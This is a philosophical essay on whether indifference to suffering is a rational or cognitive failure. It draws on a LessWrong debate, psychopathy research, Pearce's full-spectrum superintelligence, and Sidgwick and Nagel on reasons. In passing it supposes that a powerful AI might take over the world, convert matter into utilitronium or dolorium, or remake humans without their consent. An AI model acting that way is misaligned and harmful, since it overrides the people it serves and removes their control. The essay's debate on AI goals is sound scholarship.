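# Whether indifference to others' suffering is a failure of intelligence: psychopathy, rationality and superintelligent AI

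## The dispute and the distinctions it depends on

Philosophers, psychologists and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether an agent that does not care about others' suffering is making a mistake. Some hold that the agent has missed a fact about the world or failed to act on a reason that applies to it. Others hold that the agent may know everything, reason flawlessly and still want other things. Moral philosophers have long asked this question, usually about a clever, heartless human. It now matters in practice because some researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI systems that far exceed human ability. If indifference is a mistake, a system that makes very few mistakes should not stay indifferent for long. Otherwise, greater intelligence gives no protection against indifference, and the system's builders have to get its goals right by other means.

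Commenters on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and the risks of AI, argued about many of these questions in a few short comments in 2013. They were responding to the *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), which crazy88 co-wrote as an introduction to the formal study of rational choice. The *Decision Theory FAQ* describes what an "ideal agent", perfectly rational and with infinite computing power, would choose. In one example, a diner called Jane cannot tell whether a restaurant's chef is good enough to cook monkfish, and under a cautious decision rule she should order the hamburger, which would be edible even at worst. The philosopher David Pearce, who advocates abolishing suffering through biotechnology, objected, commenting as davidpearce, that Jane was not an ideal agent because she had ignored a cow's much stronger preference not to die.

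The thread then moved from hamburgers to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined, very capable agent whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, described it there as an accurate model of which actions lead to which outcomes, combined with a rule that always picks the action with the most expected paperclips. An agent with that design need not feel pleasure or pain. Pearce asked how such an agent could learn what pain feels like without changing its goals. He wrote that anyone who is not profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it".

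A commenter called shminux replied that understanding differs from empathising. Shminux said that psychopaths understand very well when other people undergo such states but do not empathise with them, and that a paperclip maximiser might likewise read human emotion better than most humans do and exploit it. Pearce countered that psychopaths have "a profound cognitive deficit" because they fail to see through the impression everyone has of being the centre of the universe. Shminux doubted that psychopaths would agree, since they could see the same trait as "a cognitive advantage" that leaves them with their full intelligence and no empathy to interfere with it. Shminux also suggested that psychopaths might see through the impression and not care.

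Neither of them cited a study of psychopaths in these replies. Pearce later agreed that a psychopath can often predict other people better than they can predict themselves, and can know that his victims suffer, but he still held that the psychopath is under an egocentric illusion. Another commenter, ArisKatsaris, suspected that this side of the thread was a quarrel about words, since anyone who includes empathy in the meaning of "understanding" will find that nobody understands suffering without sharing it. That suspicion is partly right. "Rational", "understand" and "empathy" each had at least two meanings in the thread, and these have to be separated to see how much disagreement remains.

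### Goals and two kinds of rationality

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The paperclip maximiser will also want steel, electricity and perhaps the goodwill of its neighbours, but only while they help it make paperclips. The distinction matters because the dispute is about whether a clever agent would come to care about suffering as a final goal. Nobody involved denies that such an agent may be kind when kindness helps it achieve other goals.

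Intelligence can mean skill at reaching whatever final goals an agent already has. This skill can be called instrumental intelligence, and a burglar who plans a break-in well has some of it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" in this sense for his orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His definition, as *The domain of orthogonality* quotes it, is "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) stresses that this definition is meant to leave out any notion of rationality with values built into it.

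Substantive rationality is more demanding. An agent has it to the extent that it responds correctly to reasons, which may include reasons to have some final goals and not others. If a stranger's agony gives anyone who could relieve it a reason to do so, then a man who sees it, could easily help and doesn't care enough to do so is substantively irrational, however well he plans. But if reasons come only from what a person already wants, and the man wants nothing that helping would serve, he has made no error.

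Philosophers also speak of structural rationality, which is coherence among an agent's own attitudes, such as having consistent beliefs or intending the means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* explains why many philosophers distinguish it from responding to reasons. A man who intends to poison his neighbour and knows he must first buy the poison, but does not intend to buy it, is incoherent. Yet it would be strange to conclude that his murderous intention gives him a good reason to buy it. By treating coherence as a separate requirement, a philosopher can say that he is incoherent without accepting that he has such a reason.

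The example of Jane's hamburger shows how easily the senses of "rational" can be confused. The *Decision Theory FAQ* defines a rational decision as the one the agent has most reason to make at the time, which a believer in substantive rationality could accept. But it then measures what Jane has reason to do by her own preferences, and so leaves out the cow's. In his collected comments, *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), Pearce allows that one can define "rational" to exclude the preferences of others, but asks why anyone should favour that definition. That is a fair question, and a definition cannot answer it. Pearce cannot settle the dispute by definition either, because an agent that lacks rationality in his sense may still be extremely good at getting what it wants.

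### Understanding, feeling and caring

"Understanding another mind" also has two senses. Predictive understanding is having an accurate model of that mind's states and behaviour. Experiential understanding is knowing what it is like to be in one of those states. A woman who has never been able to feel pain could learn from textbooks and long observation which injuries hurt most, how people's faces change and what they will do to make the pain stop. She might become better at this than most nurses, but she might still not know what pain is like. Pearce's example was the bat. He wanted to know what echolocation is like for the bat, and he could not learn that by modelling its behaviour. He meant experiential understanding when he said that the paperclip maximiser had not understood suffering. Shminux's claim that psychopaths understand suffering very well was about something closer to predictive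 understanding.

Empathy is harder to define, because people use the word for at least three things. A short article from Dalhousie University, *MAGA’s ‘war on empathy’ might not be original, but it is dangerous* (2025), concedes that a precise definition is still missing and offers two different ones. The neurologist Richard Cytowic says the basis of empathy is imagining oneself in another's place, which a person could do without emotion. The literary scholar Suzanne Keen defines it as "a vicarious, spontaneous sharing of affect", which requires emotion.

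Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is feeling something that corresponds to what the other person feels. The forum post *Great Empathy and Great Response Ability* makes the same distinction, but describes affective empathy as a part of caring. Another forum post, *Against empathy-by-default*, quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who counts both feeling others' emotions and responding to them as empathy. Both wordings include concern in affective empathy. Concern is being motivated, for its own sake, by how another being fares, and a person can have affective empathy without it. For example, someone who switches off the news because the pictures of a famine upset him has felt something on behalf of the starving, but has acted to relieve his own discomfort.

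An example shows how cognitive empathy, affective empathy and concern differ. Three people know that a man is in pain. His torturer knows it best, because he has to judge how much the man can stand and what he will say to make it stop. The torturer has sharp cognitive empathy and uses it against his victim. The doctor who arrives after he leaves has treated injuries like these for twenty years and feels very little, but she works through the night and would be glad to hear a year later that the man had recovered. She has concern with hardly any affective empathy. The man's friend feels sick at the sight of him and would do anything to help, but is a poor judge of how bad the pain is and keeps asking the wrong questions. He has strong affective empathy and concern, but the weakest cognitive empathy of the three.

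In another version of the case, the torturer feels some of his victim's distress and drinks to dull it. He then has affective empathy but no concern, or too little to stop him. So knowing that a man is in pain does not by itself determine what anyone will feel or want. The example does not refute Pearce, though, because he can reply that the torturer knows *that* the man is in pain but does not really grasp what the pain is like, and that he would stop if he did.

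### Psychopathy

Shminux's counterexample depends on what psychopaths are like, and the word's technical meaning is narrower than its everyday one. Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and impulsive antisocial conduct. Its most widely accepted measure is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), devised by the psychologist Robert Hare. Researchers use it mostly with prisoners. An assessor interviews the person, reads the case file and scores each of 20 items as 0, 1 or 2 by how well it applies, for a total between 0 and 40 (Hare and Neumann, 2009, *Psychopathy*).

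Eighteen of the items fall into four groups:

| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Interpersonal | glib charm, a grandiose sense of self-worth, pathological lying, conning and manipulation |
| Affective | lack of remorse, shallow affect, callousness and lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility |
| Lifestyle | need for stimulation, living off others, lack of realistic long-term goals, impulsivity, irresponsibility |
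| Antisocial | poor control of behaviour, early behavioural problems, juvenile delinquency, revoked parole or similar release, varied criminal record |

The other two items, promiscuity and many short marriages, count towards the total but don't belong to a group. Lack of empathy is half of one item in twenty. The whole affective group can contribute only 8 of the 40 points, so a person could score 32 without any points for callousness, shallow feeling or lack of remorse. That would be rare, since scores on the groups tend to rise together, and Hare and Neumann argue that a typical case is high on all of them. But the people in these studies are usually also impulsive, irresponsible and in prison, which makes it harder to tell what lacking the capacity for empathy does to a mind.

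Some researchers would remove criminal behaviour from the definition of psychopathy. Flórez, Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison between the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and the Comprehensive Assessment of Psychopathic Personality*, call it the main controversy over which traits define the disorder, and they compare the PCL-R with a rival model in 204 Spanish inmates. Hare (who receives royalties from the checklist) and Neumann find the case for dropping the antisocial items dubious. The dispute bears on shminux's talk of an advantage, because a scale that counts delinquency and revoked parole will tend to pick out people whose lives have gone badly.

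The usual cut-off for calling someone psychopathic is 30, which about 15% of the male offenders and 10% of the female offenders in Hare's samples reached. Some European studies use 25. The choice matters in small samples. Of the 35 men in *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, one counted as psychopathic by the American cut-off of 30, and five did by the European cut-off of 25.

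Neither number marks a natural boundary. Taxometric analysis is a set of statistical methods for testing whether scores come from a separate class of people or from a continuum. Hare and Neumann conclude from recent taxometric work that psychopathy is a matter of degree. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* reports a continuum for related traits in adolescents. "The psychopath" is thus shorthand for someone near the top of a scale that includes everyone. Pearce also said in the thread that treating psychopathy as a category is probably a mistake.

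He was less careful about the diagnosis. To support the charge of a cognitive deficit he quoted the American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-IV, on "psychopathy / Antisocial personality disorder", as if these were one condition. The confusion is easy to make, since the manual gives psychopathy as another name for antisocial personality disorder. Hare and Neumann trace the problem to the manual's third edition, published in 1980, which was meant to identify psychopathy through antisocial behaviour that clinicians could easily record, and left out the personality traits as too hard to measure reliably. As a result, a person can qualify for the diagnosis on conduct alone. According to *The 'antisocial' person*, lack of empathy is a criterion for the corresponding disorder in the World Health Organization's classification, ICD-10, but not for antisocial personality disorder in DSM-IV. *Antisocial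 personality disorder and therapeutic pessimism* points out that the later edition, DSM-5, still emphasises behaviour.

Most people classed as psychopathic on the PCL-R also meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, but most people with the disorder are not psychopathic. In *A prospective, longitudinal, study of men with borderline personality disorder*, 12% of the men who had antisocial but not borderline personality disorder scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, and the group's average score was about 15. So the passage Pearce quoted, about a pervasive disregard for the rights of others, describes how a broad group behaves and is not evidence that psychopaths misunderstand anything.

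Four positions on indifference to suffering remain. Pearce treats it as a deficit of knowledge, since an agent that fully grasped what suffering is would care about it. A second position is that it is a failure of practical reason, in which the agent knows the facts but does not respond to the reason they give it. Shminux suggests that psychopaths understand and do not care, which would make indifference a difference in goals, with no error of fact or reasoning. On the boldest reading of another remark by shminux, indifference is an advantage, because an agent without empathy keeps all its intelligence and loses only a hindrance.

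## The case that indifference is a failure to understand the world

Pearce's position is the most ambitious of the four. If he is right, someone who ignores suffering has got the facts wrong, much as people once did when they put the earth at the centre of the universe. He made the argument piecemeal, in the comments collected in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?*. Put together, it runs as follows:

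1. Each conscious being experiences the world as centred on itself. Its own body is in the middle of the scene, and its own present wants are more vivid than anyone else's.
2. The scientific picture of the world has no such centre. Everyone's experiences are equally real, and nobody's are special because they happen here and now.
3. Natural selection gave us the appearance of a centre because it helped our ancestors to survive and breed, which it would have done whether or not the appearance was true.
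4. So the fact that my wants seem to matter more is no evidence that they do. It shows only that I can feel mine and can't feel yours.
5. A perfectly rational agent does not let a gap in its own access to the facts decide what it does.
6. Therefore a perfectly rational agent would not satisfy its own weak preference at the cost of someone else's stronger one.

Pearce appeals to natural selection to explain away the appearance that one is the centre of the universe. A useful belief can be true, but if evolution would have given us this one either way, our having it is no evidence that it is true. His example is a parent who would sacrifice a small, distant country rather than lose a child, and to whom the child seems inherently more important. He grants that hardly anyone would claim aloud to be the centre of the universe. He compares the illusion to a dreamer's background assumption of being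 awake, which is never stated but affects everything else.

### Jane and Jill

In crazy88's example, a diner named Jane orders a hamburger. Pearce objects that she would enjoy a veggie burger almost as much, while having one's throat slit is exceptionally unpleasant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jane's preference for beef has a strength of 1 and the cow's preference for staying alive has a strength of 100. Jane considers only her own preference, while Jill, a diner Pearce invented for contrast, considers both and orders something else.

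Jill does not have to feel the cow's terror to do this. In one comment, davidpearce says she could reach her choice either through perfect empathy or by following a rule to satisfy the stronger preference, other things being equal. She also does not have to treat all creatures as equals, since Pearce thinks a pig's or a cow's interests outweigh those of a less sentient mosquito. And she can disregard suffering that is too far away for her to affect.

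Pearce says that Jill need not believe in moral facts. He imagines Jane and Jill as slave-owners who both reject objective moral truth. Each knows that her slaves want freedom more than she wants comfort. Jill frees her slaves, but Jane keeps hers because they cannot force her to free them. Pearce asks whether Jane's reasoning is ideal rationality or just power politics. He means his conclusion to be about rationality, so a person could accept it without taking a view on whether morality is objective.

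The invented numbers assume, though, that Jane's units of utility can be compared with the cow's. The *Decision Theory FAQ* describes utility functions constructed from one agent's choices between pairs of outcomes, and warns that they do not measure happiness. Jane's function can show that she prefers beef to beans, but not whether one of her units is larger or smaller than one of the cow's. Pearce needs a scale that runs across minds, and he thinks that pleasure and pain supply it. He suggests comparing their intensity by how hard an animal will work to get something or to avoid it. That is good enough for an easy case like Jane's. But this scale adds a good deal to the theory he was criticising, and someone who rejects the addition has not obviously misunderstood anything about cows.

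Pearce's best support comes from Jane's own future. She is out with friends and wants another drink, and she knows that tomorrow she will want, much more strongly, not to have a hangover. If she drinks because tonight's desire is the one she can feel, most people would call her irrational. Pearce says that she makes the same mistake with the cow, whose preference is also stronger than hers and also out of reach of her present feelings. (Henry Sidgwick pressed a similar comparison in the nineteenth century, and Thomas Nagel later built a theory of altruism on one.)

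The obvious objection is that Jane will still be the same person tomorrow, whereas the cow is a different being. Pearce answers by appealing to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that personal identity matters much less than people suppose. On an extreme version of that view, tomorrow's Jane is just another subject of experience, closely connected to tonight's Jane. But philosophers dispute this theory, and it isn't part of the scientific picture. It could also weaken Jane's reason to refuse the drink, since she would believe that somebody else will have the hangover.

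Pearce considers a critic who says that what is rational for an agent to do depends only on her preferences at this moment. He objects that a single moment would be an "extraordinarily impoverished basis" for a theory of rationality. He may be right, but the critic could make the milder reply that most people already care about how they will feel tomorrow. Jane therefore acts against something she wants when she drinks too much, but not when she orders a hamburger, if she wants nothing for the cow.

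### What a mind has to represent

So far, Jane knows about the cow but gives it too little weight. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, goes further and argues that her knowledge is itself defective. He judges minds by what he calls representational adequacy, which is how fully they represent the world, including other minds. This standard answers the objection that shminux would later raise about psychopaths. A mind with only predictive understanding captures the formal properties of other minds, such as which signals cause which behaviour, but misses their subjective ones. A machine could describe the formal properties of a cow in a slaughterhouse perfectly and have no grasp of its terror. If the terror is a real part of the world, the machine's representation of the world is incomplete.

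This part of the argument is strong. Anyone who thinks that experiences are real, and that some facts about them can be known only by having them, should accept that a mind which knows only formal properties is missing some knowledge. It is harder to show that this is the knowledge an indifferent agent lacks.

In reply to a commenter who enjoyed watching small creatures squirm, Pearce argues that anyone who finds another being's panic enjoyable has misrepresented it, because panic is not enjoyable. He compares this to electrical stimulation of the brain that makes everything seem funny. A father under such stimulation might laugh while his child drowned. The scene itself would seem funny to him, but the funniness would come from the electrode, and he would be wrong about what was happening to his child.

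If the father thinks that drowning is fun for the child, he has made an error. A sadist need not make that error. He may enjoy his victim's panic precisely because he knows how dreadful it is for the victim, and he would lose interest if he learned that the victim was acting. An indifferent person is even less mistaken, since he finds the panic neither funny nor pleasant. Pearce's example applies to people who project their own feelings on to the sufferer, but not to this sadist or the indifferent person.

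He would reply that neither of them represents the panic fully, and that a mind which did would behave differently. The mind he imagines is a full-spectrum superintelligence, for which he gives six provisional criteria:

- It binds information from many separate processes into a single experience of its surroundings.
- It has a self, or something that does the same job.
- It can take other minds' perspectives, including nested ones (what he believes that she hopes that they fear).
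- It can tell what is important from what is trivial.
- It can reason and solve problems in many kinds of conscious state, including kinds that no human has had.
- It has the mathematical, verbal and pattern-matching skills that IQ tests measure.

Pearce thinks faster computers clearly improve only the last of these. He calls this kind of intelligence "autistic", and he calls an unconscious machine that has it a "zombie Hyper-Autist". In philosophy, a "zombie" behaves like a conscious being but has no experiences. The labels are Pearce's own and are not evidence about autistic people, who are conscious. His argument would work just as well with the word "insentient".

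A full-spectrum superintelligence must be able to tell the important from the trivial. Pearce says that intelligence includes understanding what matters, and adds that what matters is "hugely contentious". If suffering counts as important, an agent that treats it as trivial is not a full-spectrum superintelligence, however much else it knows. This kind of intelligence is then linked to benevolence partly by definition.

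In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, Pearce also anticipates the charge that what he calls empathetic intelligence is only agreeableness, a personality trait. He replies that reading minds is hard intellectual work that sometimes requires keeping track of five or six layers of who thinks what about whom. That is true, but it shows only that cognitive empathy is a form of intelligence. Pearce himself says that a selective understanding of others makes people better interrogators and torturers. He blames the selectiveness, and expects a complete and impartial understanding to have the opposite effect.

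Pearce bases this expectation on mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which someone who sees another person cut a finger may feel a stab of pain too. He quotes a woman with the condition, Alice, who cannot understand how anyone enjoys violent films. He imagines a superintelligence with a much more general form of the condition, so that it would feel every creature's pains as its own. He argues that such a mind could not wantonly hurt others, because it would be hurting itself.

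Even if a mind that feels agony must want it to stop, this argument has two problems. The first is that the superintelligence would want to end its own pain, and it could do so without helping the sufferer. It could dull the mirrored feeling, stop observing, as someone might switch off the news about a famine, or kill the sufferer quickly. Pearce's argument therefore requires the superintelligence to have concern for the sufferer as well as affective empathy.

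The second problem is the word "wantonly". People who feel their own pain still run marathons and have teeth pulled, because they want something else more. A superintelligence might likewise accept everyone's pain because it wants paperclips more. Pearce comes close to accepting this. In the LessWrong thread, he allows that if a shortage of paperclips caused a superintelligence anguish beyond anything humans can feel, it would be entitled to put its own anguish first. Such a machine could represent human suffering perfectly and still sacrifice people's interests to its own.

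When the blog Qualia Computing reprinted this part of the essay as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, a reader, G Gordon Worley III, objected that Pearce assumes a superintelligence would model other minds as humans do, by reusing the machinery it uses to model itself. A system that modelled them differently would have no reason to develop empathy. The blog's author, algekalipso, answered that such a system might well take over the world but would not count as full-spectrum, because it would not understand every subjective point of view. This reply saves the claim by restricting it to systems that have that understanding. Someone building an AI would still need to know whether it was going to be full-spectrum, and could not infer this from its power.

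Pearce acknowledges this limit and accepts that an insentient optimiser could be extremely dangerous. It might turn the available matter into "utilitronium", his word for matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, or into "dolorium", which would produce as much misery as possible. In either case, it would not understand what it had done.

He also doubts that a full-spectrum mind, though benevolent, would want humans, whom he calls "omnivorous killer apes", to go on living in their present form. He thinks it might remake us into something blissful without asking. Elsewhere he says that if he expected an AI to improve itself explosively and did not want to become utilitronium, he might regard classical utilitarians who build AI as a severe threat to human existence.

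His last concession is that ordinary people share psychopaths' egocentric illusion to some degree, and that by the standards of some later and wiser species we may all be "quasi-sociopaths". On this view, normal people, who look after their friends but eat meat, have a milder form of the psychopath's defect, rather than knowledge that psychopaths lack. This is consistent, but it makes psychopaths much weaker evidence for his view. If almost everyone is under the illusion and most people still care about somebody, something other than freedom from the illusion must explain why they care.

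### Preferring without a mistake

Jane is not going to become a superintelligence that feels all pains as its own. To show that she is irrational as she is, Pearce has to show that a false belief about her place in the world implies a fault in her preferences. This is the weakest step in his argument.

Suppose that Jane has a complete description of the world, written entirely in the third person, which records what every creature wants and how strongly. It includes Jane Smith, who would slightly prefer beef this evening, and a cow that would very much prefer to live. Jane believes every word. She wants Jane Smith to have a nice dinner and does not care what happens to the cow. She doesn't think that Jane Smith is the centre of anything, or that Jane Smith's pleasures are more real than the cow's. Her mother could read the same description and want the same thing, while knowing that her daughter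 is one of several billion people. Neither woman has to hold a false belief to have this preference.

Jane's behaviour can't show whether she secretly feels that she is special, as Pearce might argue, or simply cares more about Jane Smith, because she would act the same way in either case. A better test is to correct the belief and see whether the preference goes away. A man who runs because he thinks a bear is behind him will stop when he learns that it is a dog. But most people learn at school that the universe does not revolve around them, and they still prefer their own comfort. An illusion can persist after we discover it, and two lines of equal length may still look unequal after we have measured them. Yet a carpenter who has measured them will cut his boards to the right length. Jane can still order the hamburger after thinking the matter over calmly and agreeing with everything Pearce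 says about the universe, which suggests that her preference does not depend on an illusion.

Standard decision theory allows for a person who understands that others are suffering and is indifferent to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the usual assumption is that an agent's beliefs and her desires or values together determine her choices, though this is disputed. On that assumption, two agents who agree about all the facts can choose differently because they want different things.

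One could try to close the gap by tying desire to belief. Perhaps a rational agent desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good, so that correcting all her beliefs would correct her desires as well. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, discuss the philosopher David Lewis's attempt to state this idea within decision theory, and his proof that the statement fails. The proof is short in its simplest version, where a thing is either good or not. Let A be some outcome and let G be the claim that A is good. The proposal is that the value of A to the agent, V(A), equals her probability for G:

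V(A) = P(G)

In the decision theory Lewis was using, V(A) is the average value of the different ways in which A might come about, each weighted by how likely it is if A is true. Learning that A is true therefore leaves V(A) unchanged. If the proposal is to hold both before and after she learns it, then learning A must also leave her probability for G unchanged:

P(G | A) = P(G)

This has to remain true whatever she learns. Now suppose she learns that at least one of A and G is true, which she was unsure of before. Her probability for G goes up, but her probability for G *given A* stays the same, because A already guaranteed what she has learned. The two probabilities are no longer equal, so the proposal fails.

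Lewis's result rules out one precise way of making desire follow belief, but it does not show that values are beyond reason. Hájek and Pettit look for other ways that escape the result. One of them, which they call the indexicality loophole, makes a thing's goodness depend partly on the state of mind of the agent judging it. That would help Pearce little, because he needs the cow's life to have the same importance whoever is judging.

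His own answer is that Jane's preference is arbitrary. If no point of view is special, she has no grounds for favouring one creature's wants and neglecting the rest. He compares her to a patient whose brain has been surgically divided and who favours the preferences of one half over those of the other. The charge has some force, because Jane cannot name anything about herself that would convince a stranger that her dinner matters more than the cow's life.

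But the argument assumes that a final preference needs a ground that anyone would have to accept, and on the instrumental view of rationality it doesn't. Every chain of "I want this because it gets me that" has to stop somewhere. Jane's stops at her own dinner, and Jill's stops at satisfying the strongest preferences, whoever has them. The scientific picture of the world has no centre, but it doesn't follow that everyone's preferences should be added up by strength. Jill could have given priority to whoever is worst off, or counted each creature once, without getting any fact wrong. To show that Jane's stopping place is worse than Jill's, Pearce has to hold that the cow's terror gives Jane a reason to spare it whether or not she cares. If it does, Jane's fault is that she doesn't respond to that reason, and she could have that fault while knowing everything there is to know about the cow.

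## The case that indifference is a failure of practical reason

Jane will probably deny that the cow's terror gives her any reason to spare it. Philosophers who disagree need to start from something she accepts, and they often choose prudence, which is concern for one's own future.

Suppose Ruth has a cracked tooth. It doesn't hurt today, but she knows it will be agonising tomorrow unless a dentist treats it this afternoon, which would take half an hour. Her neighbour Martin has the same problem, but he can't get to the dentist unless Ruth drives him, which would take her another half hour. If Ruth misses her own appointment just because the pain hasn't started, most people will call her irrational. If she leaves Martin at home because the pain will be his, they will call her selfish, but many of them will hesitate to call her irrational.

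Philosophers who follow David Hume in tying reasons to desires can say that missing the appointment goes against what Ruth already wants, just as the extra drink goes against what Jane wants. But Ruth might not care about tomorrow's pain until it arrives. Anyone who thinks she would still have a reason to see the dentist accepts that a pain can give a person a reason regardless of what she currently wants. The next step is to show that Martin's pain can give Ruth a reason too.

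### Sidgwick and the egoist's way out

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, treated prudence as a self-evident principle, and one that an egoist, who thinks it rational to pursue only his own happiness, already accepts. According to *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development* (2019), he held that a mere difference in time is no reasonable ground for caring more about one moment of consciousness than another. The nearness of a pain matters only because it makes the pain more certain. Beside this principle he set two others about people in general. Applied to the cracked teeth, his reasoning goes like this:

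1. A pain tomorrow matters as much as an equally certain pain today.
2. From what Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, one person's good is no more important than another's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other.
3. A rational being ought to aim at good in general, and not just at one part of it.
4. So Ruth ought to give Martin's toothache the same weight as her own.

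Sidgwick extends Ruth's concern for her own toothache to Martin's by treating her relief as part of the general good. If she agrees that her relief makes the world better, and not merely that it makes her better off, she will find it hard to explain why Martin's relief should count for less.

But Ruth can refuse to agree, as Sidgwick himself pointed out. An egoist may say that his own happiness is the rational end *for him* without accepting that it is part of any universal good, and then the proof does not apply to him. Sidgwick thought that the distinction between one individual and another was "real and fundamental", and he did not see how anyone could prove that it should make no difference to a person's ultimate ends. Martin's toothache is not part of Ruth's life in the way that her own tomorrow is. Sidgwick even shared the view that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness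 to any other end. He concluded that morality would be completely rational only if someone could show that duty and self-interest agree. He thought the only rational way to win over an egoist who resists the proof is to show him that morality serves his own happiness.

G. E. Moore found this concession absurd. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he complained that Sidgwick never defined what it means for an end to be rational "for himself". Moore thought that if Ruth's relief is good, it is simply good, and all that is private about it is that she gets it. But Ruth can give the phrase a clear meaning by saying that each person has a reason to seek relief from his or her own pain. This principle applies to everybody, and it doesn't commit her to thinking that her relief is good from anyone else's point of view.

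Sidgwick had a better reply, which was that the egoist's principle can be challenged too. If Ruth may ask why she should give up half an hour for Martin, then a Ruth who cares only about the present may ask why she should give it up for herself tomorrow. Parfit later used this comparison against egoism, arguing that an egoist lets reasons depend on who someone is but not on when the person is choosing. The comparison is a problem for an egoist who values prudence, but it doesn't show that Ruth must help Martin, because she could also be consistent by caring about neither his toothache nor her own tomorrow.

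### Nagel and the reality of other people

Nagel (1970), in *The Possibility of Altruism*, tried to give the proof that Sidgwick thought was unavailable. He held that altruism is one of the basic rational requirements on desire and action. By altruism he meant a willingness to act for the sake of other people's interests, which need not involve any great sacrifice. In outline, and with Ruth as the example, he argued as follows:

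1. Tomorrow is as real as today. If tomorrow's toothache will give Ruth a reason to want relief, it gives her a reason to arrange the relief now. To deny this would be to treat the present as the only real time.
2. Ruth is one person among others who are equally real. She can describe the afternoon impersonally, as one in which a woman and a man both have cracked teeth, without mentioning that she is the woman.
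3. When she judges that she has a reason to get her tooth treated, the judgment inclines her to do it. If she judges the same thing about the woman in the impersonal description, that judgment must also incline her to want the tooth treated.
4. The impersonal judgment applies equally to the man. So Ruth has a reason to want Martin's tooth treated, and to help.

Nagel says that if Ruth stops before the last step, she is a kind of practical solipsist. A solipsist believes that only his own mind exists. Ruth believes that Martin has a mind, but when she decides what to do, she treats her own reasons as the only real ones.

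The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, explains why Nagel thought that people already accept that anyone's pain gives other people reasons. Suppose a stranger on a train is leaning on Ruth's swollen jaw. She will dislike it, but she will also resent it, and her resentment includes the thought that her pain gives him a reason to stop. She is no one in particular to him, so she must think it gives him a reason simply because it is a person's pain. She therefore can't make an exception when the pain is Martin's.

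Ruth's best answer is that she can take Martin to be fully real without sharing his reasons. She believes that his tooth will hurt as much as hers would and that he has an excellent reason to see a dentist. She also believes that everyone has a reason to relieve their own pain, and she would go on believing it if she forgot which of the two neighbours she was. She denies only that Martin's reason is also hers. Nagel rules this out only by requiring an impersonal judgment to move her in the same way as a judgment about herself, and she disputes that requirement. Her resentment on the train commits her at most to thinking that people should not *inflict* pain on one another, and she did not cause Martin's pain.

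Thomas (2026) writes in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, that Nicholas Sturgeon demolished Nagel's argument in 1974 and that Nagel then abandoned it. Thomas tries to repair the argument with a thought experiment about an impersonal, all-knowing observer who controls what everybody does. The observer knows exactly what it is like to be Ruth and to be Martin, including that each has a sense of being "me", and it has no reason to favour either. It then jumps into Ruth's mind and thinks, "I am Ruth." Thomas argues that the observer has learned nothing, because it already knew that Ruth feels like Ruth, and so it can't have acquired a reason to favour her.

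One could object that knowing who one is can greatly change what it is rational to do. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. A complete description of the shop would not have stopped him unless he could tell which shopper he was. Thomas might answer that Perry had wanted to stop the mess all along and learned only how to do it. In the same way, learning whose body it now controls does not tell the observer whose pain is worth relieving.

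That answer is reasonable, but Thomas still has a problem with the observer before it jumps. He says nobody has given it any values, and he distinguishes having a reason to promote everyone's interests equally from merely having no reason to do otherwise. Such an observer would not favour Ruth over Martin, but it would not have to care about either, and it could leave both in agony without being partial. Thomas's thought experiment may count against selfishness, but it does not count against impartial indifference.

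Nagel discussed a similar problem after his first argument had failed, in a 1979 lecture called *The Limits of Objectivity* (The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, 2024). He admitted that someone who had only a view of the world from nowhere could not tell that anything mattered. But people also know how things seem to the individuals in that world, and a toothache seems terrible to whoever has it. The question is what to make of that appearance on reflection.

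Nagel used two of Parfit's terms to state the options. A reason is agent-relative if its general form refers to the person who has it, as in "anyone has a reason to do what is in his own interest". It is agent-neutral if its general form does not, as in "anyone has a reason to reduce the amount of misery in the world". Ruth's toothache might be not bad at all, bad only for Ruth, or simply bad, in which case anyone has a reason to want it to stop. Nagel thought hardly anyone could believe that it wasn't bad at all, since that would mean that a person has no reason to keep his hand off a hot stove. He also thought it peculiar to say that the pain is bad only for Ruth, since she would then have a reason to take an aspirin, but there would be no reason for her to have one.

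An egoist will not find this peculiar, because many reasons are like that. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), as Korsgaard recounts, Nagel gave the example of someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro. The climber has a good reason to go up, but nobody else need have any reason to help him. Nagel thought pain was different. The climber chose his project, but Ruth will not choose to want her toothache to stop. She will want it to stop because it is awful, and it would be just as awful in Martin's jaw. In the Tanner lecture, Nagel imagines a man in hospital with severe burns who understands why his groaning neighbour has a reason to take a painkiller, but asks how the neighbour's pain could give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls the question crazy, because the man knows the pain is awful and that gives him a reason.

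Nagel extends the argument from Ruth's toothache to Martin's by denying that the badness of her pain depends on its being hers. But Ruth can accept that the pain would feel the same to either of them and still point out that only one of them will feel it. Nagel concedes that she would not be contradicting herself, because it is logically conceivable that pain gives reasons only to the sufferer. He still holds that this is unreasonable, just as it would be unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger (Hume's example of a preference that reason can't fault). He also says that finding his view self-evident somewhat handicaps him in arguing for it.

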